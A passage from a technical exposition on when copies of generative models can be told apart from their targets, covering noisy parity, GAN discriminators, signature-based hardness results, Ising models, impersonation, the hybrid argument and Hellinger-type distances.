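| Parity with 10% noise, fixed secret | 0.4 | negligible | 0.4 |

The order doesn't matter for the generator, because the generator has no lasting secret that could be built into a circuit. It also doesn't matter in the world of hidden halves if the halves have no short description, because then no small circuit could contain them.

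Outcome indistinguishability fixes the target before the distinguishers. A circuit with about a thousand gates can compute any particular 1,000-bit parity, so the coin-flip copy fails if the class of distinguishers contains all circuits of that size. No efficient copier can pass either, because with ε = 0.1 the copy would have to answer with the parity on at least 80% of prompts, and comparing its answers to neighbouring prompts would reveal the secret. Noisy parity is therefore as hard to copy under this version of the weaker standard as it is to learn, while under the cryptographers' version the coin-flip copy is enough.

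The right order depends on whom the distinguisher represents. Outsiders know how such targets work in general but not this target's secret, so for them the distinguisher is chosen first. The secret is chosen first when the distinguisher represents the target's owner or anyone who obtains the secret later.

### Copies that fool neural networks

In the cases so far, the copy has been more random than the target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, study the reverse case, where the target is a natural distribution and the copy generates its outputs from a seed that is too short. They ask whether a generative adversarial network must have learned the target distribution if no polynomial-size discriminator network can distinguish its outputs from samples of the target.

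They measure closeness by *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the copy's outputs to turn its distribution into the target's. Unlike total variation distance, it treats two images that differ slightly in every pixel as nearly the same. Exponentially large discriminators could detect any noticeable Wasserstein distance. Chen and colleagues show that polynomial-size ones cannot, if *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. For a broad family of targets, there is a generator network of constant depth whose outputs stay a constant Wasserstein distance from the target, while every polynomial-size discriminator has a negligible advantage. (The discriminators must also be reasonably smooth, so that small changes in the input can't cause enormous changes in the output.)

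The generator's distribution is far from the target because a generator with m seed bits has at most 2ᵐ different outputs, and no distribution on so few points can approximate a *diverse* target. The theorem covers only diverse targets, but Chen and colleagues expect any realistic distribution of images to be diverse. They also assume that a constant-depth network can produce the target from uniform noise.

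The generator combines groups of pseudorandom bits into binary fractions, which look like random numbers between 0 and 1, and feeds these into the target's own network. If a discriminator could tell its output from the target's, attaching the same layers to the front of that discriminator would give one that tells the pseudorandom bits from random ones. An extra layer at the start lets the generator take Gaussian noise, as generators do in practice, instead of seed bits. Locality keeps the generator simpler than the discriminators it fools, whereas a network that imitated an arbitrary pseudorandom generator might be far less smooth than any discriminator in the class.

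Chen and colleagues tested a generator that Oded Goldreich proposed, using 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three seed bits and the AND of two others. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to distinguish the generator's output from uniformly random strings. None did better than random guessing on test data.

This is evidence about networks trained in the usual way, but other efficient methods can break a generator this small. If someone knows which seed bits feed each output, guessing seven of the seed bits turns about 50 of the 200 equations into linear equations in the remaining 43 bits. That is usually enough to determine nearly all of them, and there are only 128 guesses to try. The theorem concerns much longer seeds, for which this attack would have to guess far more bits. Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary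 training is unlikely to produce such a generator, so something in the training process may steer real networks away from it.

Chen and colleagues show that it would be a breakthrough in complexity theory to prove, without cryptographic assumptions, that a generator fools discriminators. Suppose someone found an explicit generator that turns m random numbers into somewhat more than m log m, and proved that no constant-depth discriminator of slightly more than linear size can tell its outputs from uniform random numbers. Then TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, meaning that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates cannot compute everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can.

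The proof uses the generator to define a hard problem, which is to decide whether the generator could have produced a given string. A small circuit that solved this noticeably better than chance, on an equal mix of generated and uniform strings, would be a distinguisher. Proving that no distinguisher exists therefore proves that small circuits can't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the best lower bound for such circuits had not improved in over two decades. The barrier applies only to copies that stretch a short seed. If the target is uniform, uniform bits fool every distinguisher without any assumption. The coin-flip copy of noisy parity also needs no assumption to fool every single-example distinguisher fixed in advance.

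### Whether random bits count as a copy

One objection is that a copier that outputs random bits hasn't copied anything, since it ignores its data and would produce the same copy for every key. Chen and colleagues suggest an answer by asking whether statistical closeness is too strong a goal. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the copy from the target, the copy should be good enough for people and for any later application, since those presumably run in polynomial time too.

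Suppose someone uses the target's outputs as the random numbers in a traffic simulation and measures how often a jam forms. If replacing the target with the copy changed that frequency by more than ε, the simulation would itself be a distinguisher with advantage above ε. The same holds for any efficient use whose outcome one can check efficiently without the secret, so in this sense the user loses nothing by using the copy.

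But a user without the secret may deal with people who have it. Suppose a bank shares a key with a customer and accepts a payment order x only if F(x) accompanies it. Someone who replaces the customer's program with a source of random bits can't see any difference in the outputs, but the bank rejects every order. The argument therefore has to cover everyone whose reaction matters to the user. It also applies only to the present, because a stored output that looks genuine today may be identified as fake once the key leaks.

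The argument also doesn't cover a user who receives the program itself. An exact copy of the target contains the key, or something equally useful, so its owner can compute F(x) for any x, which a source of random bits doesn't allow. Such a source can even give different answers if the user submits the same x twice, though a copier could fix this by using a pseudorandom function with its own key.

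The objection therefore holds for copies that have to work with the target's partners or replace the target's program, but not for copies whose outputs only reach outsiders. Who counts as an outsider depends on the target. If the target outputs a digital signature instead of F(x), anyone with the public key can do the bank's check.

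## Targets whose outputs can be verified

A *signature scheme* produces the digital signatures that would let anyone check the bank's orders. It has three efficient procedures. Key generation turns a random seed into a secret key and a matching public key. Signing uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. Verification uses only the public key to accept or reject a message and its signature.

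In a small example of the RSA signature scheme, the public key is the number 33 with the exponent 3, and the secret key is the exponent 7. To sign the message 2, the signer computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To verify it, anyone with the public key can compute 29³ = 24,389 and divide by 33, which leaves the remainder 2, the original message. Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use numbers too large to factor.

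In this bare form, RSA signatures are easy to copy. Suppose the target picks a random number below 33 and outputs it with its signature. A copier can pick the signature first. It draws a random number σ and outputs the remainder of σ³ as the message. Each number below 33 is the remainder of exactly one cube, so the copy has exactly the target's distribution, although the copier still can't sign a message that somebody else chooses. (Real RSA signatures scramble the message before signing it, which blocks this trick.)

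A target is hard to copy only if nobody can produce a valid signature for even one new message. In the version of this requirement that fits copying, an attacker receives the public key and signatures on many random messages. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has a noticeable chance of producing a valid signature on a message outside that list. Cryptographers usually require security even when the attacker chooses which messages are signed.

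### How a copy becomes a forgery

Suppose the target picks a random ℓ-bit message and outputs the message and its signature, always signing with the same secret key. Anyone with a good copier for this target could forge signatures as follows.

1. The forger receives the public key and N signed random messages, which have the same distribution as N outputs of the target.
2. The forger runs the copier on them and obtains a copy.
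3. The forger draws one output from the copy and submits it.

One distinguisher answers 1 if the signature is valid and the message is not among the N examples. It answers 1 on the target's outputs with probability at least 1 − N/2^ℓ. If its advantage against the copy is at most ε, it answers 1 on the copy's outputs with probability at least 1 − ε − N/2^ℓ, and each such output is a successful forgery. With 256-bit messages and a billion examples, N/2^ℓ is below 10⁻⁶⁸, so even a copy with ε = 0.9 would yield a forgery about once in ten attempts. If the scheme is secure, this distinguisher therefore has an advantage close to 1 against any copy an efficient copier can produce.

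The argument needs one efficient distinguisher, which has the public key and the list of examples but no secret, and it doesn't use statistical closeness. Hardness disappears only if the class of distinguishers is too weak to run the verification procedure.

The message must be new, because otherwise the crude copier that repeats stored outputs would pass without forging anything. For the same reason, there must be too many messages to collect. With 20-bit messages, about fifteen million outputs of the target would usually include all of the roughly one million signed messages, and the copier could then reproduce the target exactly. A new signature on an old message is not enough, because some schemes let anyone turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message.

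The distinguisher also needs the target's public key. A copier can generate its own pair of keys and sign as many new messages as it likes. If each output includes the public key, and the distinguisher has no other information about the target, this copy is perfect. A single output with the copier's random key has the same distribution as one with the target's random key, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. The distinguisher therefore doesn't need the secret key, but someone must either give it the target's public key or choose the distinguisher after that key is set.

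### Recognising solutions without being able to produce them

De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, used signatures to show that some very simple targets are hard to copy. In their setting, the target picks uniformly among the inputs that satisfy an unknown condition from a known class. The copier sees samples from the target and must build a generator within a small total variation distance of it.

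A polynomial-time algorithm can copy the solutions of any condition given by one halfspace. But if certain signature schemes are secure, no subexponential-time algorithm can copy the solutions of every intersection of two halfspaces. The same holds for 3-CNF formulas, which require every clause in a list to be true, each clause being an OR of three variables or their negations. Both hardness results rule out even very poor copies, whose distance from the target is exponentially close to 1.

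One converts signatures to formulas by writing the verification procedure as a circuit with the public key built in. Each gate gets its own variable, and a few short clauses force that variable to equal the gate's output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, the clauses are "not a, or not b, or g", "a or not g" and "b or not g". A last clause requires the circuit to accept. Each valid signed message then corresponds to exactly one solution. The forger can turn signed messages into solutions by running the circuit, and turn the copy's solutions back into signed messages by reading off the message and signature bits.

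The target is uniform over all valid message-signature pairs, but the forger's examples come from the signing procedure. To make the two distributions match, De and colleagues use schemes where each message has exactly one valid signature. Their main example relies on a variant of the standard RSA assumption.

De and colleagues state the theorem for total variation distance, but the hardness also holds under the weaker standard, because anyone can check a proposed solution against the formula. For 3-CNF formulas, the check can be built from examples alone. One can start with every possible clause of three literals and delete each clause that some example violates. All the clauses of the true formula remain, so any assignment that satisfies the remaining clauses is a true solution. After enough examples, nearly all of the target's outputs satisfy the remaining clauses too.

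A copier can thus learn to recognise the target's outputs almost perfectly and still be unable to produce a new one. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* studies the opposite direction, whether the ability to copy brings the ability to classify data. For 3-CNF formulas, classification is easy but copying is not, so copying can be strictly harder.

### A target that is easy to run and hard to copy

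Solutions of these formulas are hard to produce even for someone who has the formula. A realistic target differs because its owner can run it to produce outputs. De and colleagues wrote that their signature method cannot establish hardness when solutions of a known condition are easy to sample. For such classes they used message authentication codes. The same secret key produces and checks the tag on a message, as in the bank's original arrangement, so only someone with the key can expose the copy.

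In November 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues got around this limit by putting the seed of the signature scheme into the target's description. Each target in their class has a description (p, s), where p is a public key and s is a seed that may or may not have generated p. The target's outputs contain p, a message, a string where the signature would go, and a tag.

- If s generated p, the outputs are the validly signed messages, with a tag of zeros.
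- If s did not generate p, the outputs include every combination of a message and a possible signature. Valid combinations have a tag of zeros, and invalid ones have a tag that contains s.

Anyone who has the description can run the target. With a correct seed, they get the secret key and can sign random messages. With a wrong seed, they can pick a random message and signature, check whether the signature is valid and attach the right tag. The possible outputs are also easy to count, since there are 2^ℓ if the seed is correct and 2^(ℓ+d) if it is wrong, where d is the length of a signature.

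A copier can also easily find a member of the class that fits the examples. If it has seen only valid signed messages, it can take their public key and add any wrong seed. This target could have produced every example, and the copier can sample from it quickly. But only one in 2ᵈ of its outputs is valid, so for 256-bit signatures the copy would practically never output a signed message that passes verification.

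The forgery argument rules out an efficient copier that gets within distance ¼ of every target with probability at least ⅔. A forger using such a copier would succeed with probability at least ⅔ × (¾ − N/2^ℓ), which is almost ½. Because the check is public, the same bound applies to copies tested only by the distinguisher that has the public key and the list of examples.

Kalavasis and colleagues also give a copier that works whenever one can fit labelled data, learn by statistical queries, and efficiently sample and count the elements in intersections of members of the class. The signature class meets all of these conditions except efficient sampling from intersections. The intersection of two members with the same public key and different wrong seeds is exactly the set of valid signed messages, so sampling from it would mean forging signatures without having seen any.

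### Ising models with known parameters

The same method works for a family of distributions from physics. An *Ising model* describes n spins, each equal to +1 or −1, with

$$\Pr[x]\propto\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_i h_ix_i\Big).$$

A positive J_ij makes spins i and j tend to agree, and h_i biases spin i towards one of its two values. In *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, Risteski and Vuong (2026) construct Ising models that no efficient copier can learn to sample from, even when given every J_ij and h_i along with many outputs. The proof assumes that the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard in suitable groups.

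The construction represents each wire of a verification circuit by a spin and sets the interactions so that wrong gate values are extremely unlikely. Strong local fields fix the spins for the public key and for the circuit's final answer, "accept". Nearly all the probability then lies on configurations that encode valid signed messages. Anyone can compute the model's parameters from the public key, so giving them to a copier provides no information that a forger lacks. This result is much stronger than the one for the pseudorandom targets of Kearns and colleagues, where a copier that has the function's description can run it.

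The interactions in this first model are very strong. Risteski and Vuong then replace each spin with a large group of spins whose majority represents the original, and spread each strong interaction over many weak ones. The difficulty of copying depends on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix J. Earlier work had given efficient copiers for gaps below 1. For every γ above 1, Risteski and Vuong construct hard models with gaps between 1 and γ, so copying becomes infeasible in the worst case as soon as the gap exceeds 1. Known algorithms can still recover J and h from outputs of these hard models, so a copier can learn the target's parameters without getting any closer to producing new outputs.

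Except with a tiny probability, an efficient copier for these models fails in one of two ways. Its output either contains a message from the training data, which Risteski and Vuong call memorisation, or belongs to a set of configurations that the target almost never produces, which they call hallucination. They compare messages instead of whole configurations because a copier can easily reshuffle the spins within a group without changing the message.

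An efficient discriminator that has the training data can therefore tell the target from anything an efficient copier produces. It decodes the message, looks for it on the list and checks the signature. In a generative adversarial network, a discriminator could detect every bad copy of these models, but no efficient training method could use that information to find a good one. This is the opposite of the problem with the generators of Chen and colleagues, which no efficient discriminator can detect.

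The models also rule out *sample amplification*, an easier task in which the copier doesn't have to build a generator, only turn k outputs into k + 1 that look like independent draws from the target. If all k + 1 were valid and had different messages, at least one message would be missing from the original k, and its signature would be a forgery.

### When only the holder of a secret can check

Outsiders can see these copies fail because anyone can verify the outputs. It isn't enough for valid outputs to be hard to produce. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a target that has a secret seed b of λ bits and outputs the pairs (i, H(b, i)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where H is a random function that anyone can query. After each output, the copier has to name a valid pair that the target hasn't yet revealed, but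 it doesn't have to match any distribution.

A copier with unlimited time never makes a mistake, because it can list all the seeds that fit the outputs so far and search for a later i at which they all give the same output. Such i are rare, but there are infinitely many, so the search always succeeds. A copier limited to polynomially many queries per output makes exponentially many mistakes on some seeds. But checking a pair also requires the seed, so an efficient outsider can't tell the copier's wrong values from correct ones. To such an outsider, random values are as good a copy of this target as of a pseudorandom function.

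In Naor and Rothblum's impersonation setting, the judge, Alice, does hold the secret, which she shares with Bob. A known procedure draws the secret, and each of Bob's messages may depend on it, on his earlier messages, on fresh coin flips and on private notes he keeps between rounds. Eve knows both their programs and sees every message, and eventually she has to produce Bob's next one. She succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution of her message is within total variation distance ε of the distribution Alice expects.

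The task would be impossible without two details of this definition. First, Eve decides when to stop. Bob might send the same greeting for a thousand rounds before he starts using the secret, so no fixed number of rounds would always be enough, but Eve knows Bob's program and can see that she has learned nothing from the greetings yet. Second, Eve only has to predict Bob's messages as well as Alice could from the shared secret and the past messages. Bob may know more than Alice does. He could flip a coin, keep the result to himself and announce it in the next round, and neither Alice nor Eve could predict it.

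With unlimited time, Eve can use a simple strategy. She keeps track of how likely each possible secret is, given the messages so far. If secrets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ/2 all predict nearly the same next message, she picks one of them and follows its prediction. Otherwise she watches another round. In that case the likely secrets disagree about what Bob will do, so his next message tells her something about which one is right. Naor and Rothblum prove that her uncertainty about the secret, measured as entropy, then falls by at least ε²δ/32 on average. If there are |S| possible secrets, the uncertainty starts at no more than log|S|, so she needs at most

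$$\frac{64\,\log|S|}{\delta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. For a 128-bit secret with ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 82 million. The true number may be much smaller, since the lower bound they prove grows only like 1/δ + log|S|/ε. Either way, a shared secret of fixed length can protect Alice from an unlimited Eve for only a limited number of rounds, however cleverly Bob uses it.

Eve's strategy may take exponential time, because it goes through all possible secrets. If one-way functions exist, no efficient strategy works for every Bob. For example, Bob's secret could be the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and he could send the next block of its output in each round. Alice can compute every block in advance. If an efficient Eve could do the same, she could tell the generator's output from random bits.

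The harder direction is to show that Eve can always succeed efficiently if one-way functions do not exist. The proof uses the function that takes the coin flips used to draw the secret and run Bob, and returns the public messages. This function is easy to compute, so without one-way functions it must also be easy to invert. By an earlier theorem of Impagliazzo and Luby, Eve can even choose nearly uniformly at random among the sets of coin flips that would have led to the messages she saw. Each set determines a secret, so she can sample secrets with about their probability given the messages, instead of listing them.

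Eve also has to determine whether the likely secrets give similar predictions for the next message. She samples a secret and compares its prediction with the average prediction of all the secrets, again by inverting an efficient function. A hidden bit in this function decides which of the two predictions produces the next message. Inverting the function usually reveals the bit better than guessing would if the predictions are far apart, but not if they are close. After many repetitions, Eve knows whether to stop or keep watching. Her comparison is less precise than an unlimited Eve's, so the number of rounds in the proof grows like log|S|/(δ²ε⁴). This growth is polynomial, but with the same 128-bit secret and the constants in the proof, it gives about 10¹⁴ rounds, which is too many to be practical.

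Together, the two directions prove the equivalence between impersonation and one-way functions. (Strictly, the theorem concerns functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily at every large length.) The equivalence holds whether or not Alice is limited to efficient tests. Without one-way functions, Eve's message is statistically close to Bob's and would usually fool Alice even if she had unlimited time. If one-way functions do exist, an efficient Alice can catch every efficient Eve for some choice of Bob.

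Alice doesn't even need to share Bob's secret. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. So if one-way functions exist, Bob can sign a new random message in each round, and anyone who has his public key and remembers his earlier messages can expose Eve.

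## Distinguishers with many samples or access to the original

Alice judges Eve on a single message, and most of the distinguishers so far also judge one output at a time. A distinguisher that sees many outputs from the same source, or has access to the original, can detect copies that pass every single-output test. The simplest example is the crude copy that stores m outputs of the target and repeats them at random.

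### How a replaying copy passes

The replaying copy makes a distinguisher A answer 1 with probability equal to the fraction of stored outputs that A accepts. The stored outputs are independent draws from the target, so this fraction is probably close to A's acceptance rate on the target. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that the two differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For a class 𝒜 of distinguishers, one can add up these probabilities (a *union bound*). The chance that any of them has advantage above ε is then at most 2|𝒜|e^(−2mε²), which equals δ when

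$$m=\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

There are 2^1,000,000 distinguishers with million-bit descriptions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is about 693,000 and m is about 139 million. If the outputs are 256-bit strings, the list takes up 4.4 gigabytes. It fools all of these distinguishers at once, whatever the target. This includes any distinguisher chosen after reading the list, because a million bits are too few to make much use of it. They can hold about 3,900 of the stored strings, and a distinguisher that accepts only those strings has an advantage of about 0.00003.

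In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), Arora, Ge and colleagues applied the same reasoning to neural networks. There are infinitely many discriminators with p parameters, but nearby parameters give nearly the same discriminator, so a list of about p log p/ε² training examples is enough to fool them all. Such a list can be a poor copy by other measures. For a high-dimensional Gaussian target whose outputs lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre, they show that a list of any polynomial length has a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from the target, which is farther than a copy that always outputs the centre point.

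### How repetition gives it away

If the target picks among 2²⁵⁶ strings, two equal outputs are strong evidence that they came from the copy. When the replaying copy has m stored outputs, the chance of at least one repeat among k outputs is about 1 − e^(−k²/2m), which reaches one half at k ≈ 1.18√m. For the list of 139 million, that is roughly 14,000 outputs, and with 28,000 the chance is 94%. The judge only has to sort the outputs to find a repeat. To keep the chance of a repeat below ε, the copier must store about k²/(2ε) outputs, which is a hundred times as many if the judge sees ten times as many.

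Replaying fails sooner if the target answers prompts. A copy that has stored 139 million answers to random 100-bit prompts has the answer to about one prompt in 10²². It needs some rule for answering the rest, and whether it passes depends on that rule.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday calculation to test the image generators of the time. They generated a batch of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed the same face. For two of the three kinds of network tested, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that those networks could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces, although they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs. The third kind needed batches of 1,000. The duplicated faces did not closely resemble any training photograph,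 so the networks were not reproducing stored data. The test can mislead if a generator produces one image very often, because duplicates then appear quickly even if the rest of its output is diverse. Arora and Zhang accept this because they consider such repetition a fault too.

### The hybrid argument

Seeing k outputs instead of one can increase a distinguisher's advantage by at most a factor of k. This bound comes from the *hybrid argument*, which goes back to Goldwasser and Micali. For example, if a distinguisher A receives three outputs and has advantage 0.3, then replacing three outputs of the target one at a time with outputs of the copy changes the probability that A answers 1 by 0.3 in total, an average of 0.1 per replacement. A single-output distinguisher can achieve advantage 0.1 by picking one of the three positions at random, putting the output it is judging there, filling the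 earlier positions with outputs of the copy and the later ones with outputs of the target, and running A.

Therefore, if no distinguisher given one output can detect a copy with advantage above ε/k, no distinguisher given k outputs can detect it with advantage above ε. With k = 100 and ε = 0.05, the tolerance in the copier's correction loop falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the bound on the number of rounds rises from 100 to a million.

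The argument works only if the single-output distinguisher can fill the other positions. An algorithm can do this if the target and the copy are both efficient and it can run them. Dwork and colleagues use the argument for distinguishers that can query the copy and have collected outputs of the target beforehand. A circuit doesn't need to run either model or collect outputs, because suitable outputs can be built into it. For the replaying copy, the argument turns the search for repeats into a single-output distinguisher that contains thousands of the stored strings and recognises them. Its guaranteed advantage is only ½ divided by 14,000, or about 0.00004, so it doesn't conflict with the tolerance of 0.05.

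When no efficient algorithm can generate a target's outputs, one extra output can be enough to make the target detectable. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, constructed, for every k up to a polynomial in n, a target that no efficient algorithm can tell from random strings using k outputs, but that an efficient algorithm can detect with k + 1. For k = 1, the target has a fixed secret line y = a + bx over a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, and each output is a random point on it. The line is chosen so that a lies in the first half of the field. One point reveals almost nothing about the line, but two points determine it, so a distinguisher can compute a from two outputs and check which half it is in. For random pairs, a lies in the first half only 50% of the time, so the advantage is about ½. For larger k, a polynomial of degree k replaces the line.

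A circuit with a and b built in would recognise a single point, so the hybrid argument still holds against circuits. Goldreich and Meyer's *Computational Indistinguishability* shows that a distribution on a tiny number of strings can look uniform to every efficient algorithm, even though circuits can easily recognise it. Noisy parity is an even more extreme case when one chooses the distinguisher before the secret. A single example is useless even with unlimited time, but about 1,900 examples determine a 1,000-bit secret. The distinguisher cannot produce more examples with the same secret, so it cannot fill the other positions in the hybrid argument.

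### Why the same advantage can grow at different speeds

The hybrid argument gives only an upper limit, and the real gain is often much smaller. For example, two copies can both have a one-output advantage of 0.01 but differ in how many outputs a judge needs to detect them. In the first case, the target is a fair coin and the copy lands heads 51% of the time. In the second, the target produces a particular output 1% of the time and the copy never does. With 69 outputs from the second target, a judge has an even chance of seeing that output, which gives an advantage of one half. Reaching the same advantage with the coin takes about 4,500 flips.

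In *Products of Distinguisher Hulls*, Steinberger and Zhang (2026) give an example with two outputs, heads and tails. If the target lands heads with probability ¾ and the copy with probability ¼, the best advantage is ½ with either one flip or two. If the target always lands heads and the copy is fair, a second flip raises the best advantage from ½ to ¾ because it gives another chance to see tails.

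The *Hellinger distance* captures this difference. For distributions P and Q, its square is

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_y\left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2.$$

With unlimited computing power, the best advantage on k outputs is at least 1 − e^(−k·d_H²) and at most √(2k·d_H²). The number of outputs needed is therefore 1/d_H², up to a constant factor. For the coins, d_H² is about 0.00005, and for the telltale output it is about 0.005, a hundred times as large.

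| Difference between target and copy | Outputs needed for advantage ½: hybrid bound | Hellinger bounds | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% or 51% of the time | at least 50 | 2,500 to 13,900 | about 4,500 |
| Telltale output 1% of the time or never | at least 50 | 25 to 138 | 69 |

A copier that knows its errors resemble a slight bias can therefore be less careful than the hybrid argument implies. To keep a distinguisher's advantage over 10,000 outputs below ε, it must keep the one-output advantage below roughly ε/100 instead of ε/10,000.

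### How many outputs an efficient distinguisher needs

The Hellinger distance doesn't account for limits on computation. It is almost 1 between uniform bits and the output of the generator that stretches a fresh 128-bit seed, so a few outputs are enough to tell them apart with unlimited computation, but no efficient distinguisher can do so with any polynomial number of outputs.

Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, found the right measure for circuits of size s. They replace the target and the copy with two stand-in distributions, each of which circuits of size s can tell from the distribution it replaces with advantage at most ε. The *pseudo-Hellinger distance* h is the smallest Hellinger distance between any such pair. For the pseudorandom generator and uniform bits, both stand-ins can be uniform,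 so h is zero. In general, circuits of size s have an advantage of at most

$$\sqrt{2kh^2}+2k\varepsilon$$

on k outputs, while somewhat larger circuits achieve at least 1 − e^(−kh²) − 2kε. As long as kε is small, the number of outputs needed is therefore about 1/h².

To prove that the larger circuits succeed, Marcussen and colleagues build one. They start with a predictor that estimates how likely each output is to have come from the copy rather than the target. If this predictor is multicalibrated, it sorts the outputs into about 1/ε groups, and small circuits gain almost nothing from knowing more about an output than its group. The stand-ins have the same group frequencies as the real distributions and are identical to each other within each group. So the best way to tell them apart is to look up each output's group, divide the copy's frequency for that group by the target's, and multiply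 these ratios over all k outputs. For example, an output from a group that contains 30% of the copy's outputs and 20% of the target's multiplies the product by 1.5. A product above 1 points to the copy. This test works equally well on the real outputs because it uses only their groups.

The larger circuits may have to be much larger than the smaller ones, because their size grows as sk/ε⁶, plus a term polynomial in k and 1/ε. With 100 outputs, keeping 2kε at 0.1 requires ε = 0.0005, which makes 1/ε⁶ about 6 × 10¹⁹. Dwork and Tankala reduced this factor to 1/ε², or four million in this example, by using a predictor that is only multiaccurate and calibrated overall. They also used supersimulators to remove the gap between the two circuit sizes for a suitable size between s and k^(O(1/ε²))·s, which depends on the target and the copy.

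Steinberger and Zhang represent each distinguisher as a point in the unit square, whose coordinates are its probabilities of answering 1 on the target and on the copy. The points for all circuits of a given size, together with mixtures of them, form a region. They show that the region for one output determines the region for k outputs, up to a small error and a polynomial increase in circuit size. The region also shows the tradeoff between the rates of false alarms and missed detections, which a single distinguishing advantage does not.

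### Querying the original

Suppose the target is a random table of yes-or-no answers and the copy flips a coin for each answer. A judge who doesn't know the table cannot tell them apart until a prompt appears twice, because answers to different prompts look like coin flips in both cases. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) uses this fact to show that certain calibration errors are undetectable with far fewer than √N samples, where N is the number of possible inputs. A repeat becomes likely after about 1,200 samples for 20-bit prompts and about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit prompts.

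A distinguisher with access to the original can take a prompt and an answer, send the prompt to the original, and output 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the original is deterministic, this distinguisher always outputs 1 on the original's answers and outputs 0 on the copy's answers exactly when they are wrong, so its advantage equals the copy's error rate. No other distinguisher can do better, because for a deterministic original the error rate equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompt-answer pairs. The test needs few queries, since a copy that is wrong on 1% of prompts has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 prompts without a mistake.

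For deterministic targets, the weaker standard therefore amounts to ordinary accuracy. The coin-flip copy of the random table needed no data to fool efficient outsiders, but it now fails with advantage ½. To pass with ε = 0.05, a copier must have seen the answers to at least 90% of prompts, since it can only guess the rest. For a pseudorandom function, a single query is as useful to the distinguisher as the secret key, and no efficient copier can pass. The same comparison works for a language model that always picks the most likely next word, although the comparison counts any difference in wording as an error.

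Comparison becomes less reliable when the target is random. If the target says yes to a prompt with probability p and the copy with probability q, a fresh answer from the original agrees with the target's answer more often than with the copy's by

$$(p-q)(2p-1).$$

For noisy parity and its coin-flip copy, this difference is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on every prompt. Taking the majority of several fresh answers raises it towards the full distance of 0.4. But if the target flips a fair coin, the difference is zero whatever the copy does. For short answers, a distinguisher can avoid this problem by querying both the target and the copy. It uses on the order of 1/ε² queries to each to estimate p and q to within ε, then outputs 1 if the target gives the answer it received more often than the copy does. Its advantage is close to the total variation distance.

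Estimating probabilities by counting answers doesn't work for long random outputs. Suppose the target writes 100 words and chooses each one from two equally likely options. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts for a prompt, so two answers practically never match, and the estimate would take more than 10³⁰ queries. Now suppose the copy uses only a random half of these texts. The total variation distance is ½, but a judge who only has samples sees no difference until a text repeats, which takes about 10¹⁵ answers to the same prompt. The same problem arises for a pseudorandom generator with fresh seeds. Querying the original only produces more outputs, and a circuit could already have those built in, so by the hybrid argument they don't help. Detecting a bad copy requires another property that can be checked, such as a valid signature.

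### When the original reveals its probabilities

Some targets are evaluators as well as generators, meaning that they also report how likely they were to give an answer. For yes-or-no answers, this is the setting of prediction indistinguishability. The simple test by Dwork and colleagues for this setting answers 0 more often the further a reported probability is from the real answer. On a prompt where the target's probability is p and the copy's is q, the test's signed advantage is (p − q)(2p − 1), the same as for comparison with a fresh answer.

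A copy that passes the test must still be accurate when the target is only nearly deterministic. If the target's probabilities are within τ of 0 or 1 on average, any copy that passes with tolerance ε has an average error of at most 4τ + ε, which is 0.09 when τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. The test has no power if every true probability is ½, but a distinguisher that can look up the target's probability p doesn't need to see the answer. It can output 0 with probability equal to the gap between p and the probability it was given. This gap is always zero for the target, so the distinguisher's advantage equals the copy's average error, which is the total variation distance. If the class includes this distinguisher, every copy that passes is statistically close to its target.

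Access to probabilities also solves the problem with long outputs, as long as the copy's probabilities are available too. Two lookups then show whether the original or the copy is more likely to produce a given text, so an efficient distinguisher can achieve an advantage equal to the total variation distance.

If a distinguisher can see the original's probabilities but not the copy's, whether it can detect the copy depends on the target. A pseudorandom generator gives probability zero to almost every random string, so its probabilities would expose the uniform copy immediately. If the target has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts, the original's probabilities don't help detect a copy that uses only half of them. The copy's own probabilities would reveal it, because they are zero for the other half of the target's texts. A replaying copy's probabilities would reveal it even faster, because they are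 zero for every text outside its list.

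## From yes-or-no answers to generated text

When the target answers yes or no, a copy needs only one probability per prompt. When the target is a language model that writes text, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens and 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred. No copy can store a separate probability for each. The definition of outcome indistinguishability is easy to extend to generated text, but the learning algorithm becomes far too slow.

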